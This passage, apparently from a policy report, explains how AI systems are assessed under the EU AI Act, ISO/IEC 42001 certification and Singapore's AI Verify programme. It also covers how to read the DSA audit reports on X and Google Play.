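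The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service.

The first standard published was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, but it did not yet have legal effect under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law before its reference can appear in the Official Journal. EN 18286 passed this stage on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows EN 18286 can now expect an authority to presume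 that it meets the Act's quality management requirements. The other standards were still in development in October.

The software firm knows in some detail how to organise its procedures for testing the CV tool, but it does not yet have a harmonised standard for what the tests should show.

Countries have also been slow to designate notified bodies. The rules for designating them have applied since August 2025, but a country first needs an authority to do it. Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law only in July 2026. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026) welcomed the law and called for processes for designating assessors to be built up quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, tracks which national authorities each country has designated, and in June 2026 it still described its overview as a work in progress.

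The clearest sign of progress is that the German testing company DEKRA has become the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems under the Act, according to BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*. Before DEKRA can act as a notified body, a member state must also designate it and notify the Commission. It is unclear how many bodies have completed these steps.

A designation covers only certain types of system, identified by a list of codes that the 2026 amendments introduced. To assess the stadium system, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. The list also includes AI agents, under "emerging" technologies. These codes should stop a laboratory that specialises in lifts from certifying face recognition, but they also divide a small supply of assessors into smaller groups.

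Other amendments are meant to increase the supply of notified bodies. An organisation that wants to become a notified body under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law provides for this. A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also get a transition period. They may check AI systems in those products without an AI Act designation if an authority has already assessed their independence, competence and staffing against the Act's standards. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028, eighteen months after the amendments took effect. Recital 18 describes the power to check systems without a designation as lasting eighteen months, but Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying. The difference could matter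 to the maker of the stroke detector, because its usual notified body may have applied for a designation but not yet received it when the rules for products start in August 2028.

### The argument over self-assessment

Lawmakers let most providers assess themselves because, according to recital 125 of the Act's original text, professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, and systems such as hiring tools pose different kinds of risk. The recital therefore limits third-party assessment outside product law to biometrics, at least for an initial phase.

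Events since then have strengthened this argument. If every hiring tool, exam-marking program and credit scorer in the EU needed assessment by a notified body in December 2027, sound products would wait in a long queue along with faulty ones. The EU had this problem with medical devices, and in 2023 it extended the transition to its new device law by several years, in large part because notified bodies could not get through the work. A regulator facing such a backlog has poor options, since it can either keep useful products off the market or lower the standards for becoming a notified body.

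Cost is the other practical argument. Mills (2026), in the trade news article *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. For the software firm with €500,000 in assets, the added cost would be 5 to 8 per cent of that, and most of the work would be the same whoever did the assessment. If the estimate doesn't include a notified body's fee, an outside assessment would cost more. The European Parliament and Council have tried to reduce the burden on small and medium-sized firms with a simplified documentation form that notified bodies must accept.

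The cost per person falls as a system affects more people. If the CV tool scores a million applicants, even €40,400 comes to about four cents each. Self-assessment is harder to defend for a tool that half the supermarkets in Europe use than for one with a handful of customers, yet the Act treats the two alike.

Supporters of self-assessment can also point out that signing has consequences for the provider. Authorities can demand the documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. They can order a system off the market and impose fines far larger than Kazakhstan's, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

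For small firms, though, the lower of the two limits applies. If the software firm has a turnover of €2 million a year, it can be fined at most €60,000. With a one in ten chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €6,000, about a quarter of the lowest estimate of the cost of compliance. The threat of losing the whole market for its product may deter the firm more, but that also depends on somebody finding the fault.

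The main weakness of internal control for hiring tools is that neither the rejected applicant nor the supermarket is likely to notice if the provider's own check is poor. The public database will show a declaration of conformity that looks like any other provider's. The law requires an outside assessor for the stroke detector, even though doctors and hospital records can reveal at least some of its mistakes. Lawmakers seem to have decided which systems need outside assessment based more on where assessors already existed than on where they would add most.

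The open-ended requirements make the problem worse, because a provider that sets its own threshold and judges its own results fails only if it chooses to. Harmonised standards should help. They will also determine how much outside scrutiny biometric systems get, because a provider that follows them in full need not use a notified body. It therefore matters who writes the standards and how. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make their development more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

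On balance, the shortage of assessors is a good reason not to require notified bodies for all Annex III systems in 2027, but a weak reason to rule them out permanently. Article 43 already lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to the other seven fields without a new law, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity is fairly easy to measure. To find out how well internal control works, authorities would have to pick some self-assessed systems at random, repeat the providers' tests and publish how often they get the same results. The Act lets them obtain the documents and, within limits, test the systems, but it doesn't require them to run such a survey.

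## Voluntary certification and how it compares with EU conformity assessment

A provider whose CV tool needs only internal control can still pay an outsider to examine its work. The best-known option is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can apply, so the software firm and the supermarket chain could each hold a certificate.

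Certification bodies such as BSI and SGS carry out the audits. They follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies combines clauses from both in its checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which covers the whole process from application to renewal.

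### From application to renewal

The software firm first proposes the certificate's scope, meaning the activities, products and sites it will cover. The certification body has to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks of the AI system concerned, but the checklist does not require a firm to include everything it sells. If the firm also makes shift-planning software, it could seek a certificate for that work alone. Its sales staff could then truthfully tell the supermarket that the firm has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, even though no auditor had looked at how it builds the CV tool. The certificate has to state its scope, and the firm may not imply that it covers anything else, but a buyer who sees only a logo on a website will not know what the certificate covers.

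The firm also decides which controls it needs. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which compares the standard with Singapore's testing framework, shows that they include an AI policy, a way for staff to report concerns, records of the data used and a process for assessing a system's impact. The firm records which controls apply, and why it has left out the others, in a "statement of applicability". A firm that builds everything in-house might leave out controls on suppliers. The certificate has to cite the version of the statement it is based on, so a customer can ask for that version.

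Stage 1 of the audit is mostly about design. The auditors read the firm's policies and risk assessment, judge whether the firm is ready for stage 2, and write a report they use to plan it. They might find, for example, a rule that engineers must compare men's and women's scores before each release of the CV tool.

In stage 2 the auditors check whether the firm does what its documents prescribe. They interview staff, watch people work and read a sample of the records. They might pick three of last year's twelve releases and ask for the comparison of scores for each. If one is missing, they record a "nonconformity". Before the certification body can issue a certificate, the firm must correct any major nonconformity and the body must verify the correction. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six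 months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit within twelve months of the certification decision and then at least once a calendar year. This audit is narrower than the original and covers complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. In the third year they examine the whole management system again. If the firm refuses these visits or seriously fails to meet the requirements, the certification body suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the firm hasn't solved the problem by then, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

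### A certificate for the organisation

None of these steps requires an auditor to run the CV tool. If the firm's rules tolerate an average gap of three points between men's and women's scores, and its records show a gap of 2.8 points at every release, the firm has followed its own procedure. A competitor whose tool has a gap of 0.2 points, but whose engineers test it irregularly, would probably fail the audit. The certificate still has some value, because the competitor may not notice if its gap grows, but an applicant would do better with the competitor's tool today.

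The audit does consider some results. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the organisation has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system. The audit team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. If the complaints file contained forty letters from rejected applicants aged over fifty, a good auditor would ask why the firm's impact assessment had missed the problem. These checks are limited, however, because the firm sets its own objectives and rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

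Under the certification rules, every certificate must include a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The firm may not put the certification body's mark on a product or its packaging. According to a note that NABCB reproduces, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

Marketing about certificates tends to be less precise. Cedars Digital (2026), a Singaporean company that makes carbon accounting software, presented its SGS certificate as a promise that the AI behind its products "is governed properly, without compromise". SGS's representative made the narrower claim that the company had set up a governance framework in line with international standards. An audit of the management system can support that claim, but it can hardly show that the AI is governed "without compromise", since auditors see only a sample.

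Companies that want evidence about a product can buy separate testing. BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026) describes independent testing of a company's AI model and use of data, to show that models and datasets "are performing as reported". A model with mediocre accuracy could presumably pass if the company had reported that accuracy. A certification body can also include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a wider product certification scheme, so that it does not have to examine the management system twice.

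### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certification bodies

Someone who has spent ten years auditing factories' quality procedures may know very little about machine learning. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 with extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The main ones are:

- Each auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and must have spent at least one year on work involving AI.
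- Each auditor must have completed at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems, and must have recent experience of auditing other management systems.
- The team as a whole must understand risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias, as well as the methods that the client uses.
- The certification body must calculate the length of the audit by a set method and may not cut the total.
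- It may not outsource audits or advise its certification clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management.
- It must have insurance or an equivalent arrangement in proportion to its clients' turnover.

One year of work with AI is a fairly low requirement for someone who has to judge whether a firm's bias tests make sense, though team members can pool some of their technical knowledge. Until the end of 2027, team leaders can also substitute experience from three audits of information security management for the three AI audits they would otherwise need.

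Certification bodies have weaker access than EU notified bodies, which can insist on seeing relevant training and test data. Before the audit, the certification body asks the client what information, such as source code or raw data, must be withheld as confidential. If the body concludes that it cannot adequately audit the management system without that information, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. Otherwise the audit proceeds, and the auditors may never see the code or data.

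Accreditation for this work is also recent. BSI was the first certification body that UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditor, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). The Dutch accreditor had already accredited BSI. A buyer should check the certificate for an accreditor's symbol, because without one there may have been no outside check on the certification body's competence.

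### Testing systems in Singapore

Singapore's AI Verify assesses the AI system itself. Two government agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, released it in May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now promotes it. Companies take part voluntarily and can do the assessment themselves or bring in an outside assessor.

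The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* contains 106 checks under eleven principles, ranging from one check for explainability to 17 for safety, with six for fairness. For each check, the framework describes a process and the evidence that would show it is in place. Under one transparency check, for example, a company should have an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. Such a check has the same weakness as a management system audit, since a company with an excellent policy can still have a poor product.

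The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) also describes technical tests, in which software assesses a model's fairness, explainability and robustness and verifies its owner's performance claims. The software originally handled models that learn from labelled examples, which could include a CV scorer trained on past hiring decisions. In May 2025 the foundation extended the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

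Generative AI is harder to test because there is no single right answer to compare its output with. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA therefore started a pilot to find out what works. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and covered ten industries. The applications listed in the foundation's brochure include an airport assistant, a tool for money-laundering investigators and a program that summarises medical reports.

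The pilot's rules required an outside tester and an application that was in use or about to be. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it. A hospital's summarising tool, for example, could use an excellent model and still retrieve the wrong patient's file.

Participants mostly wanted to test accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their particular use, and content safety. They drew several practical lessons:

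- Choosing what to test took real effort, because a tolerable error in a customer service chatbot could be dangerous in a clinic.
- Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check content safety in applications open to the public. Most of them needed test data made for the particular use, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual cases.
- Checking only the final answer could miss faults in earlier steps, such as a failed document search.
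- Human review alone was too slow at scale. Testers also used language models to grade the outputs, but people had to calibrate those grades.

These findings concern how to test and don't establish that the 17 applications were safe. The participants were volunteers, and 12 of the applications served only an organisation's own staff. In 12 cases, a person was involved in the process. The pilot therefore provides less evidence about systems that deal with the public on their own.

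In July 2025 the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Testing takes up to three months. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That figure probably includes the 17 from the pilot, because the latest group had 13. Two of the new applications closely resemble the CV tool. The testing firm Asenion examined an AI agent for hiring by impress.ai, and AIDX tested how the job site Jobstreet uses a language model to match people with jobs.

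A job applicant can learn little from either test. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants publish a case study covering matters such as the risks they considered, their methods and their difficulties, but not the results. Regulators see the results only if a participant asks for this and the regulator agrees. No regulator approves the AI application at the end. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to test a system that might do badly, which helps testers learn. But because the results are confidential, taking part in the sandbox would be a poor reason to put a system on a trusted list.

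The AI Verify Foundation has since begun to accredit testing firms. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) dates the announcement to 14 October. Firms must show technical competence and financial sustainability, among other things, and renew their accreditation after 12 months. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that an accredited firm's assessment covers only the agreed risks at the time of testing, and that buyers are still responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

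### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate standard for the Act, EN 18286, which does provide that presumption for quality management.

The two standards also have different aims. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives for AI, assesses the risks and chooses controls to match. It must consider effects on individuals and society as well as on itself, but it has considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable and which controls it can omit.

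Article 17 gives the provider of a high-risk system much less choice. Its quality management system has to ensure compliance with the Act and must include, among other things, a strategy for complying with the law; procedures for testing before, during and after development; monitoring after sale; and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A firm with a good plan for telling customers about incidents but no working procedure for telling the authorities might get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still fall short of Article 17. The supermarket chain could get a certificate as a user of AI, although Article 17 does not apply to deployers.

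A certified firm can reuse much of its work on roles, data records, risk assessment and internal audits, but it still has to compare its procedures with Article 17 or EN 18286 and fill the gaps. It does not need a certificate for EN 18286, because the presumption of conformity comes from following the standard.

Lawmakers could have given voluntary certificates more weight, as they did for cybersecurity in Article 42. A system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, that certificate concerns the system itself and comes from a scheme under EU law.

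### The five arrangements compared

| | EU internal control | EU notified body assessment | Kazakhstan's trusted list | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | AI Verify and its sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring tools | Providers of some biometric systems and of products such as stroke detectors | Nobody, but owners who want a listing need an audit | Nobody | Nobody |
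| Who assesses | The provider | A notified body | An auditor; a government agency then reviews the file | A certification body | The company or an outsider; always an outsider in the sandbox |
| What they assess | One system's documentation and design process, and the provider's quality management | The same, with access to data and, as a last resort, to the model | Lawfulness and quality of training data, prohibited functions, and general rules for information systems | The management system within the chosen scope | One system, through process checks, technical tests or both |
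| Whether anyone tests the system | The provider does, against thresholds it chooses | The provider does; the body runs its own tests if those are unsatisfactory | The two AI-specific checks do not require performance tests | The auditor does not have to | Yes, if the company uses the technical tests; always in the sandbox |
| What becomes public | The declaration and most of the database entry | The same for most Annex III systems; no database entry for medical devices | The list entry | Scope and status, on request | A case study without results, for sandbox participants |
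| How long the result lasts | Until a substantial modification | Up to four years for Annex III systems and five for products, or until a substantial modification | No published period | Three years, with yearly surveillance | No fixed period; the result describes the version tested |
| What follows from failure | The provider may not sell the system; authorities can fine it if it does | No certificate, so no sale | No listing, but the owner can reapply and may still sell | No certificate, or suspension; the firm may still sell | No legal consequence |

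Schemes marked "no" for compulsory participation in the table can be as rigorous as compulsory ones, or more so. A sandbox tester, for example, may learn more about how a hiring system behaves than anyone does under internal control. A long period of validity is not evidence of quality. A three-year certificate may be reasonable for a company's procedures, which change slowly, but a firm could retrain its CV tool thirty times before the certificate expires.

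### When buyers make a certificate compulsory

A voluntary certificate can become a condition of doing business without any change in the law. The supermarket chain could reject bids from vendors without one. An insurer could charge uncertified firms more or decline to cover them, and an online marketplace could refuse to list their software.

Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for basic protection against cyberattacks. No general law obliges companies to hold it, but since October 2014 suppliers bidding for certain central government contracts, such as those that involve sensitive personal information, have had to hold the certificate or show that they meet the same requirements. A payroll company that depends on such contracts has little choice but to meet them. Similarly, card companies require shops to meet the industry's PCI DSS security standard to accept card payments.

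The same could happen with ISO/IEC 42001, which certified companies already present as a competitive advantage. Cedars Digital's chief executive expects trust to become "the defining factor of competitiveness". If large customers agree, small AI firms will need the certificate even if they see little value in it.

If the supermarket asks only for "ISO/IEC 42001 certification", the firm can meet that condition with the certificate for its shift planner. The supermarket would do better to require that the certificate's scope include the development of the CV tool, and to ask for the statement of applicability and the name of the accreditor. It should also ask for test results on applicants like its own, because even a certificate that covers the CV tool won't provide them.

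### Fast learning or the easiest certificate

Voluntary schemes can move quickly. ISO/IEC 42001 came out more than two and a half years before EN 18286, and the Singapore pilot went from launch to published findings in about four months. Their organisers have an easier job because vague wording usually does less harm in a voluntary standard than in a harmonised one, where it can decide whether a company may sell its product.

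Voluntary schemes also let people try out tests before lawmakers choose any. Pilot participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and deliberate attacks on a system, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). If regulators later make such tests compulsory, they can start from methods that companies have used on real applications. These methods could also help specify what counts as "appropriate" accuracy under Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

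Voluntary certification is also useful across borders because accreditors in India, Britain and the Netherlands can apply the same ISO rules. A Portuguese supermarket can therefore understand an Indian vendor's certificate without learning Indian law, though the vendor still needs to complete the EU procedure for its CV tool.

Under voluntary certification, a firm chooses the scheme, the scope, the controls and the certification body, and it can keep quiet about a failure. It usually pays the assessor too, and Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that most third-party audits of algorithms now work this way. A firm can use these choices to get an easy assessment, and firms with something to hide have the most to gain from doing so.

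A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all vendors of CV tools are careful, every vendor applies for a certificate, and 90 per cent of the careful ones succeed. If only 10 per cent of the careless vendors succeed, a buyer can be 90 per cent sure that a certified vendor is careful. If the careless vendors find a lenient certification body that passes 60 per cent of them, the buyer can be only 60 per cent sure, which is slightly better than the 50 per cent chance for a vendor picked at random.

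When a voluntary certificate is easy to get and careless firms are keener to apply, certified firms can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The economist Benjamin Edelman found in 2011 that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. His result does not carry over directly to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because those audits involve far more checking than website seals did.

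The risk of an easy choice matters little in the sandbox, where the purpose is to learn and nobody gets a licence, but it matters a great deal once a buyer or a government treats the certificate as a reason to trust a system. Still, the law requires only internal control for the CV tool, so an ISO/IEC 42001 audit that covers the tool would at least bring in an outsider to check that the firm ran the tests recorded in its files.

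## What an audit report contains and how much its opinion claims

Few audit reports on AI systems are public in full. The best source of real ones is the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms. Article 37 requires every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit at least once a year. The provider has to publish the report three months after the audit ends, according to EUR-Lex. Nineteen providers did so in the first round, at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Much of each audit covers matters such as contact points and complaints, but auditors also examine recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or apps a user sees.

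These audits take place after a service has entered the market and are not a condition of entry. X and Google Play had millions of European users before the DSA existed, and a bad report doesn't take them offline, though the Commission can use it when enforcing the DSA. The reports are still close to what a listing authority would receive, because an outside auditor gives an opinion on compliance with legal requirements and explains how they reached it.

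The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the audits and provides a template for the reports. This section uses two reports from the second round as examples. The accounting firm BDO wrote the 86-page report that X (2025) published. EY wrote the report that Google (2025) published about its app store, Google Play, and it is about twice as long.

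### System, scope, criteria and period

A report should first identify the system and its version, so that a buyer can tell whether the opinion covers the product on offer or an earlier version. Platforms change too often for a single version number to be very useful, so DSA auditors name the service and the period the audit covers instead.

The report states what the auditor examined and what they excluded. The DSA has special rules for platforms where consumers buy from traders. Google interprets these rules as not applying to Google Play, because a Google company is the only trader there. EY lists them as "not applicable" and gives this reason, so a reader who disagrees can at least see that EY did not check them. Without a list of exclusions, readers will tend to assume that the auditor checked everything and found no problem.

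Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors attach three facts to every important record: whether the observation was complete, what population it came from, and what they left out and why. They cite a register of 3,413 web addresses, 82 of which had to be excluded because the software might have read only part of the page. Those 82 records were genuine records of what the software had read, but they could have misled anyone who took them to describe the whole page.

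The criteria matter even more, since "compliant" means nothing without them. DSA auditors have to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the provider uses to monitor compliance. The report on Apple's App Store (Apple, 2025) likewise lists "defining ambiguous terms" among the company's own responsibilities. For example, the DSA requires platforms to let users communicate with them "rapidly". Google counts communication as rapid "when the required steps do not hinder submitting the communication". That covers how easily a user can send a message but not how soon anyone answers it. EY printed the benchmark, so readers can judge it. BDO's criteria for X's recommender system only repeat the text of the law, so readers cannot tell what BDO counted as "plain and intelligible language".

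Criteria also need a materiality threshold, which is the size of error that would change the auditor's conclusion. For the Google Play requirements, EY typically treated a failure as material if the error rate was above 5 per cent or if a control worked for less than 95 per cent of the year, so a control could fail for 18 days without affecting the conclusion. A reader who doesn't know the threshold cannot tell how many failures "complied in all material respects" allows.

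An audit opinion applies only to the period audited. EY's opinion covers 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2025, and EY warns that compliance may deteriorate afterwards. An undated report might describe a system as it was three years ago.

### Access, procedures and sample

The delegated regulation requires a platform to give its auditors access to data, staff, computer systems and testing environments. A report on any AI system should record what access the auditor had. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the auditor looked for bias and found none or never saw the data.

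The procedures are the steps that the auditor took. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list five techniques that DSA auditors took over from financial auditing. An auditor of a system that scores loan applicants could use them as follows:

- **Inquiry:** asking engineers how the system treats an applicant with no credit history.
- **Inspection:** reading the design documents, settings or samples of code.
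- **Observation:** watching a loan officer overrule a score.
- **Confirmation:** asking a credit bureau whether it supplied the data that the vendor says it did.
- **Re-performance:** scoring a set of past applications again and comparing the results.

Only the last of these shows directly what scores the system produces. If a report omits its procedures, a reader cannot tell whether the auditor ran the system or relied on an engineer's description of it. Omitting the sample size causes a similar problem, because "no errors found" could mean none in 20 applications or none in 20,000. The delegated regulation requires auditors to justify both the size of a sample and how they chose it.

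BDO's audit of X's recommender system shows how much an opinion depends on the procedures behind it. Article 27 of the DSA requires a platform to explain the main parameters of its recommender system, including which criteria matter most and why, and to let users switch between any options it offers. To check the explanation, BDO asked staff about it, read the terms of service and the public web pages, and "ascertained the information was written in plain and intelligible language". To check the options, it opened the home page and verified that users could choose between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. It gave a plain positive conclusion on each point, such as "In our opinion, X complied with Obligation 27.1 during the Examination Period".

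The procedures support the claims that an explanation exists and that the tabs are easy to find. The published account does not mention checking the explanation against how the software ranks posts, and platforms' explanations can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok displayed a clearly worded reason would have missed this error.

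BDO may have done more than the public version shows, since that version omits the names of staff and internal documents. But its sentence about the options matches, almost word for word, the one EY wrote about Facebook a year earlier, including the phrase "directly and easily accessible from the online interface". Auditors often reuse standard wording, which isn't improper, but it means the sentence contains little information specific to X.

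The delegated regulation requires auditors to analyse compliance with every obligation, but to test the obligation itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. A recital adds that methods for auditing algorithms "should include tests", such as independently reproducing a platform's accuracy figures. Recitals guide how people read a law but do not create duties.

### Findings, reply, limitations and permitted readers

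Findings are what the auditor discovered, as distinct from what they concluded. A report that gives only the conclusion omits problems too small to change it and problems the provider fixed before the audit ended. DSA auditors must record any limited period in which a platform broke a rule, even if it complied for the rest of the year.

The provider's management then replies. Under the DSA, the reply is a separate document in which the platform describes how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explains why it won't. For example, Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) includes an entry on recommender transparency. Readers learn from the reply whether the provider intends to fix the faults the auditor found. But it is only the provider's own statement, and both BDO and EY state that they give no assurance on it.

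The limitations are easy to skip because they look like boilerplate, but they are important for interpreting the opinion. In the Google Play report, EY examined algorithms only as far as it needed to for particular legal duties, and it writes about their design, operation and monitoring that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance". A positive conclusion on recommender transparency is therefore not evidence that the recommender works well or treats app developers fairly, though many readers would have assumed it was if EY had left this statement out.

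Finally, a report should name the people who may rely on it. EY's report is for Google, the Commission and the national regulator, and expressly excludes users of Google Play. BDO accepts responsibility only to X, as far as the law allows. Anyone may read these reports, but a user harmed after trusting one would probably have a hard time suing the auditor. If a report doesn't say who may rely on it, readers other than the client can't be sure the auditor had their needs in mind.

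### Audit risk and the two levels of assurance

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. Under the delegated regulation, auditors consider three components of this risk for each obligation. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service and the obligation. Control risk is the risk that the provider's own checks fail to catch a problem. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor also misses the problem.

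Financial auditors traditionally multiply the three risks. Suppose the auditor of a loan-scoring system thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its scores violate the criteria, and a 50 per cent chance that the vendor's own checks would miss this. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of an undiscovered fault. To reduce the risk of a wrongly positive opinion to 5 per cent, the auditor needs tests that miss no more than a quarter of such faults. If the vendor's checks would catch nothing, the tests can miss no more than one in eight. These numbers are rough judgements, and the delegated regulation sets no maximum risk. But a published risk analysis lets readers see where the auditor expected faults and whether they tested most thoroughly there.

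The level of assurance determines how far the auditor has to reduce this risk. DSA auditors mostly work to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. It offers two levels:

- For **reasonable assurance**, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and writes something like "in our opinion, the company complied, in all material respects".
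- For **limited assurance**, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and writes something like "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company did not comply".

An auditor who writes "In our opinion it complies" is making a claim about the system and needs positive evidence for it. "Nothing came to our attention" describes only what the auditor noticed, which depends on how hard they looked. If the lighter tests in the loan example missed 60 per cent of faults, the risk of a clean report on a faulty system would be 12 per cent instead of 5.

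Limited assurance still has some value. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to do enough work for the result to mean something to its readers, and to follow up signs of a serious error. A buyer of a low-stakes system may not want to pay for more. But a busy reader might mistake "no problems found" for "the auditor found that it works".

DSA audits must give reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as "high but not absolute". That assurance covers only the specific claim audited, however narrow. For example, BDO could be practically certain that X has two tabs, and a user would still not know which posts the "For You" tab promotes.

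### Positive, positive with comments and negative

DSA auditors reach a conclusion on each obligation and then an overall opinion. Under the delegated regulation, the possible results have these meanings:

| Result | For one obligation | For the whole audit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied | Every conclusion is positive |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion | At least one conclusion has comments and none is negative |
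| Negative | The platform did not comply | At least one conclusion is negative |

If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor considers the benchmark too weak, the correct opinion is "positive with comments". An authority that accepted any positive opinion without reading the comments could therefore miss the auditor's main objection.

An overall negative opinion may reveal little about the extent of a platform's failures, because one failure is enough to produce it. A platform that answers a few complaints late can get the same overall result as one that ignores half its obligations. If a platform has 50 obligations and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 50 is about 5 per cent. EY softens its negative opinion on Google Play by calling it "qualified (negative)" and stating that Google complied "except for" certain matters.

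An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion issues what accountants call a disclaimer of opinion, and the delegated regulation requires an explanation. In the first round of audits, auditors issued four disclaimers on the rules about risks to society as a whole because the Commission was investigating the platforms concerned, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

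Auditors' practice is less consistent than the rules. BDO reached no conclusion on 10 of X's 75 requirements because the Commission was investigating them. It gave no negative conclusion on any of the others, yet its overall opinion was negative. BDO writes that without the 10 gaps the opinion would have been "positive with comments". "Negative" here means that the auditor could not examine everything, which differs from the meaning in the table.

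For another 14 requirements, X reported that no relevant case had arisen, so BDO assessed how X's processes were designed but not whether they worked. One is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It seems surprising that a platform of X's size had no such case in ten months, and a sceptical reader might want the auditor to find out why. Another of the 14 requirements concerns disputes settled out of court. BDO's conclusion on it was "positive with comments", and X (2025) replied that no action was necessary because it had a process ready.

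### What studies of the reports have found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second round. Nineteen overall opinions were negative, one was positive, and one was positive with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram had the same problem as BDO, open investigations by the Commission, but withheld an opinion instead of giving a negative one.

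Results for individual obligations look much better. Positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the first and second rounds, and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, which may be right, but the percentages exclude obligations on which auditors could not reach a conclusion, and the second round included platforms that were not in the first. Companies may also have learned to write benchmarks they can meet. KPMG sells such audits and carried out TikTok's in the first round, so it has some interest in showing that they work.

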